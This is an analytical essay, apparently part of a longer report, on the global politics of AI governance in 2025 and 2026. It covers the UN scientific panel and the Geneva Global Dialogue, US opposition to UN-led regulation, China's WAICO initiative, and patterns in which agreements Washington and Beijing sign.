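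In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies, again without a vote. One is a panel of 40 scientists who report each year on what is known about AI. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments, companies and others. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat said the panel went far beyond the UN's mandate.

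The panel has no power over anyone. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies in their first report because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel reported that AI agents' capacity for software work was doubling every four to seven months and that reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. These shares are close to Epoch's, although the two estimates count different things.

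The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The meeting produced no declaration for governments to sign. Its main result was a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which called for more computing power and skills in developing countries, protection of children and human rights, and more cooperation. The Dialogue is at the first step on the scale for grading commitments, an agreement to talk. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet provided for later ones.

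The Trump administration, which disputes the forum's authority, sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, rather than a minister. She spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. China supported the dialogue and was more active around it. A Chinese government research institute launched an initiative to pool methods of testing AI models at a separate summit in Geneva that week, run by the UN's telecommunications agency.

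Before the dialogue, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments in Geneva seemed more worried about being left out of AI than about AI escaping human control. China's offer of training and free models addresses that worry better than a proposal to limit compute does. An agreement on limits, including one that middle powers might start without the United States and China, would probably have to offer these countries something similar.

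Tanner and colleagues summarise, without naming speakers, a July discussion in which participants disagreed about what Geneva had achieved. Some saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, and thought the scientists had brought safety into a debate that had mostly been about access. Others found the talk in Geneva abstract. Both views seem fair, since the scientific panel's reports may prove useful but the meeting itself decided nothing.

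### Why Washington refuses

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally, as *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported. He wanted independent and sovereign nations to make the decisions rather than a bureaucracy.

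American diplomats applied this two months later, when they voted against a resolution on military AI whose main practical effect was to arrange a three-day discussion. The United States' *Explanation of vote* says the resolution "risks starting down" the path to centralised control over the technology and over American soldiers. It adds that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The discussion took place anyway, in Geneva in June 2026. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes it as the first UN gathering on the subject.

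The administration's worry that three days of talks could lead to a world authority over AI isn't absurd, although the two are so far apart that the objection can look like a pretext. The campaign for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons also began with informal discussions, and a government that is sure it will never accept the outcome of a process has some reason not to join it.

President Trump was blunter in his Shenzhen speech in November 2026. He rejected "globalist" regulation and "anything to control or stifle SI", saying "we won't allow that to happen", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). "Globalist" is a hostile word for people who put international institutions above national interests. In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed very careful management.

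He can't stop the General Assembly from passing resolutions, because no country has a veto there. But the resolutions don't bind anyone, and a limit on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States, which has most of the chips. In practice, "we won't allow that" means the United States will not join, which is nearly as effective as a veto for this kind of agreement.

The US position still allows a deal with China. The diplomats who voted against the military resolution also wrote that they welcomed engagement with other nations "outside the UN". At the Geneva weapons conference in November, the American delegation noted that Trump and Xi had been discussing human control of autonomous weapons that week. Each time, the administration objected to the UN as the place for AI rules, but it has said much less about what it would accept elsewhere.

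The United States has also been building its own groups. Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025, is a non-binding partnership to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. In November the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Members cooperate on producing and protecting AI but not on restraining it. Several of the participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues wondered what the initiative had to offer, and many of its members wanted assurances that they would keep access to American frontier models.

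### China's own organisation

China began to set out an alternative in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, when Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. He called for AI to remain under human control, for developing countries to have a bigger say and for the UN to host discussions on a new institution. He also opposed exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that Chinese officials use for American sanctions and export controls. At a conference in July 2025, the government released a 13-point action plan on subjects such as infrastructure, open-source models, shared standards and safety, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

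Xi promoted the proposal at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that autumn, after Trump had flown home. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported him as saying that the organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community".

On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva dialogue opened, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reported that eight more countries joined soon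 afterwards and that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. The later members include Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania (Fudan University, 2026).

Supporters present WAICO as a correction to the G7, a group of rich countries, and the Council of Europe, which is mainly European, because most of the world has no vote in either. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, argues that WAICO will strengthen the voice of developing countries. China's free models and training places also benefit countries that can't afford American ones.

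Critics see the organization as a Chinese bid for influence. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) complains that China put "World" in the name and left out the United States. This objection is weak because the Trump administration rejects international bodies that govern AI and would hardly have joined this one. Participants in the July discussion argued more convincingly that it had few senior signatories, no Western members and no clear commitments, and one called it an exercise in optics. They also thought that few African countries had joined, but this seems to be wrong, since The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counted ten among the founders.

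China is clearly seeking influence, as the United States did when it helped to found the UN and the World Bank, but shared rules are still possible. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2016 over American objections, attracted Britain, Germany and France and has mostly followed ordinary lending standards. But the bank had money to lend and needed the confidence of foreign investors, so it had reasons to accept outside standards. WAICO has attracted no Western country so far and has less need to please one. It would look more like a source of shared rules if it published a critical test of a Chinese model, or if its members could outvote China on an important issue.

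WAICO couldn't limit frontier AI on its own. Its members other than China have few advanced chips and no frontier developers, so any limit it adopted would mainly restrain China. If Beijing reached a deal with Washington, it might use WAICO to persuade dozens of countries to accept the terms. Not all of WAICO's members have taken sides. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July.

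### What predicts a signature

Neither government has signed anything that limits how capable its companies' models may become. The Seoul statement, which the United States signed, came closest, but ministers agreed only to work on risk thresholds, which might have led to limits. The Council of Europe convention, which governs how people use AI, exempts national security and lets each member choose how to apply it to private companies, so ratifying it would not have stopped any training runs. China did not take part in negotiating the convention and can join only by invitation once it is in force, so its absence is not a refusal.

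The weakness of a text does not fully explain whether the two powers sign it. All the texts they both signed were weak, and neither signed the military principles when these became a little firmer in A Coruña. But the United States refused the Paris statement, which asked almost nothing of it, and the Seoul texts that China refused were hardly burdensome. Organisers also tend to water down a text in the hope of getting both signatures, so its weakness may result from the two governments' reluctance as well as being a reason they sign. Strong texts are so rare that, except on autonomous weapons, nobody can say how either government would respond to one.

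Who sponsors a text seems to matter at least as much. China signed neither of the Seoul texts, which the United States and its allies had promoted, but it signed in Paris when the United States did not. Of the seven summit and conference texts in the table, the United States signed five and China four, so China's record over the whole period is no more cooperative than America's. China's record looks better since 2025 largely because American behaviour changed.

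Under Biden, the United States signed all four of those texts it was offered. Under Trump, it has signed one of three. The UN votes are better evidence because they covered the same subjects under both administrations. The United States voted for the resolution on military AI in 2024 and against its successor in 2025 (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), and it made the same switch on autonomous weapons. The comparison is imperfect because the later military resolution added the three-day discussion and the later one on autonomous weapons looked ahead to negotiations.

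The change is not mainly about AI, as Bjertén and Varella (2025) show in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. They found that in the same weeks American diplomats forced votes on resolutions about outer space, development and the environment that had recently passed without a vote. The United States was also the only country to vote against a resolution supporting the nuclear test ban, which it had last opposed in 2020, during Trump's first term. A future president might therefore reverse the AI votes as quickly as Trump did. That is encouraging for those who want the United States back in these forums, but it gives Beijing reason to doubt that the United States will keep any agreement it signs once the president who authorised it leaves office.

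The declarations the United States signed under Biden didn't commit it to slowing AI development, and his administration tightened chip export controls during the same period. Trump has given up a good deal of international goodwill, but he hasn't removed any actual limit on AI development, because the declarations didn't set one.

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, and the Trump administration wants to keep it out. If the two governments ever agreed on a limit on AI, they could accommodate both positions by following the route of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out that treaty largely between themselves, then took it to the UN General Assembly, where other countries debated it and secured some changes before voting to endorse it in June 1968.
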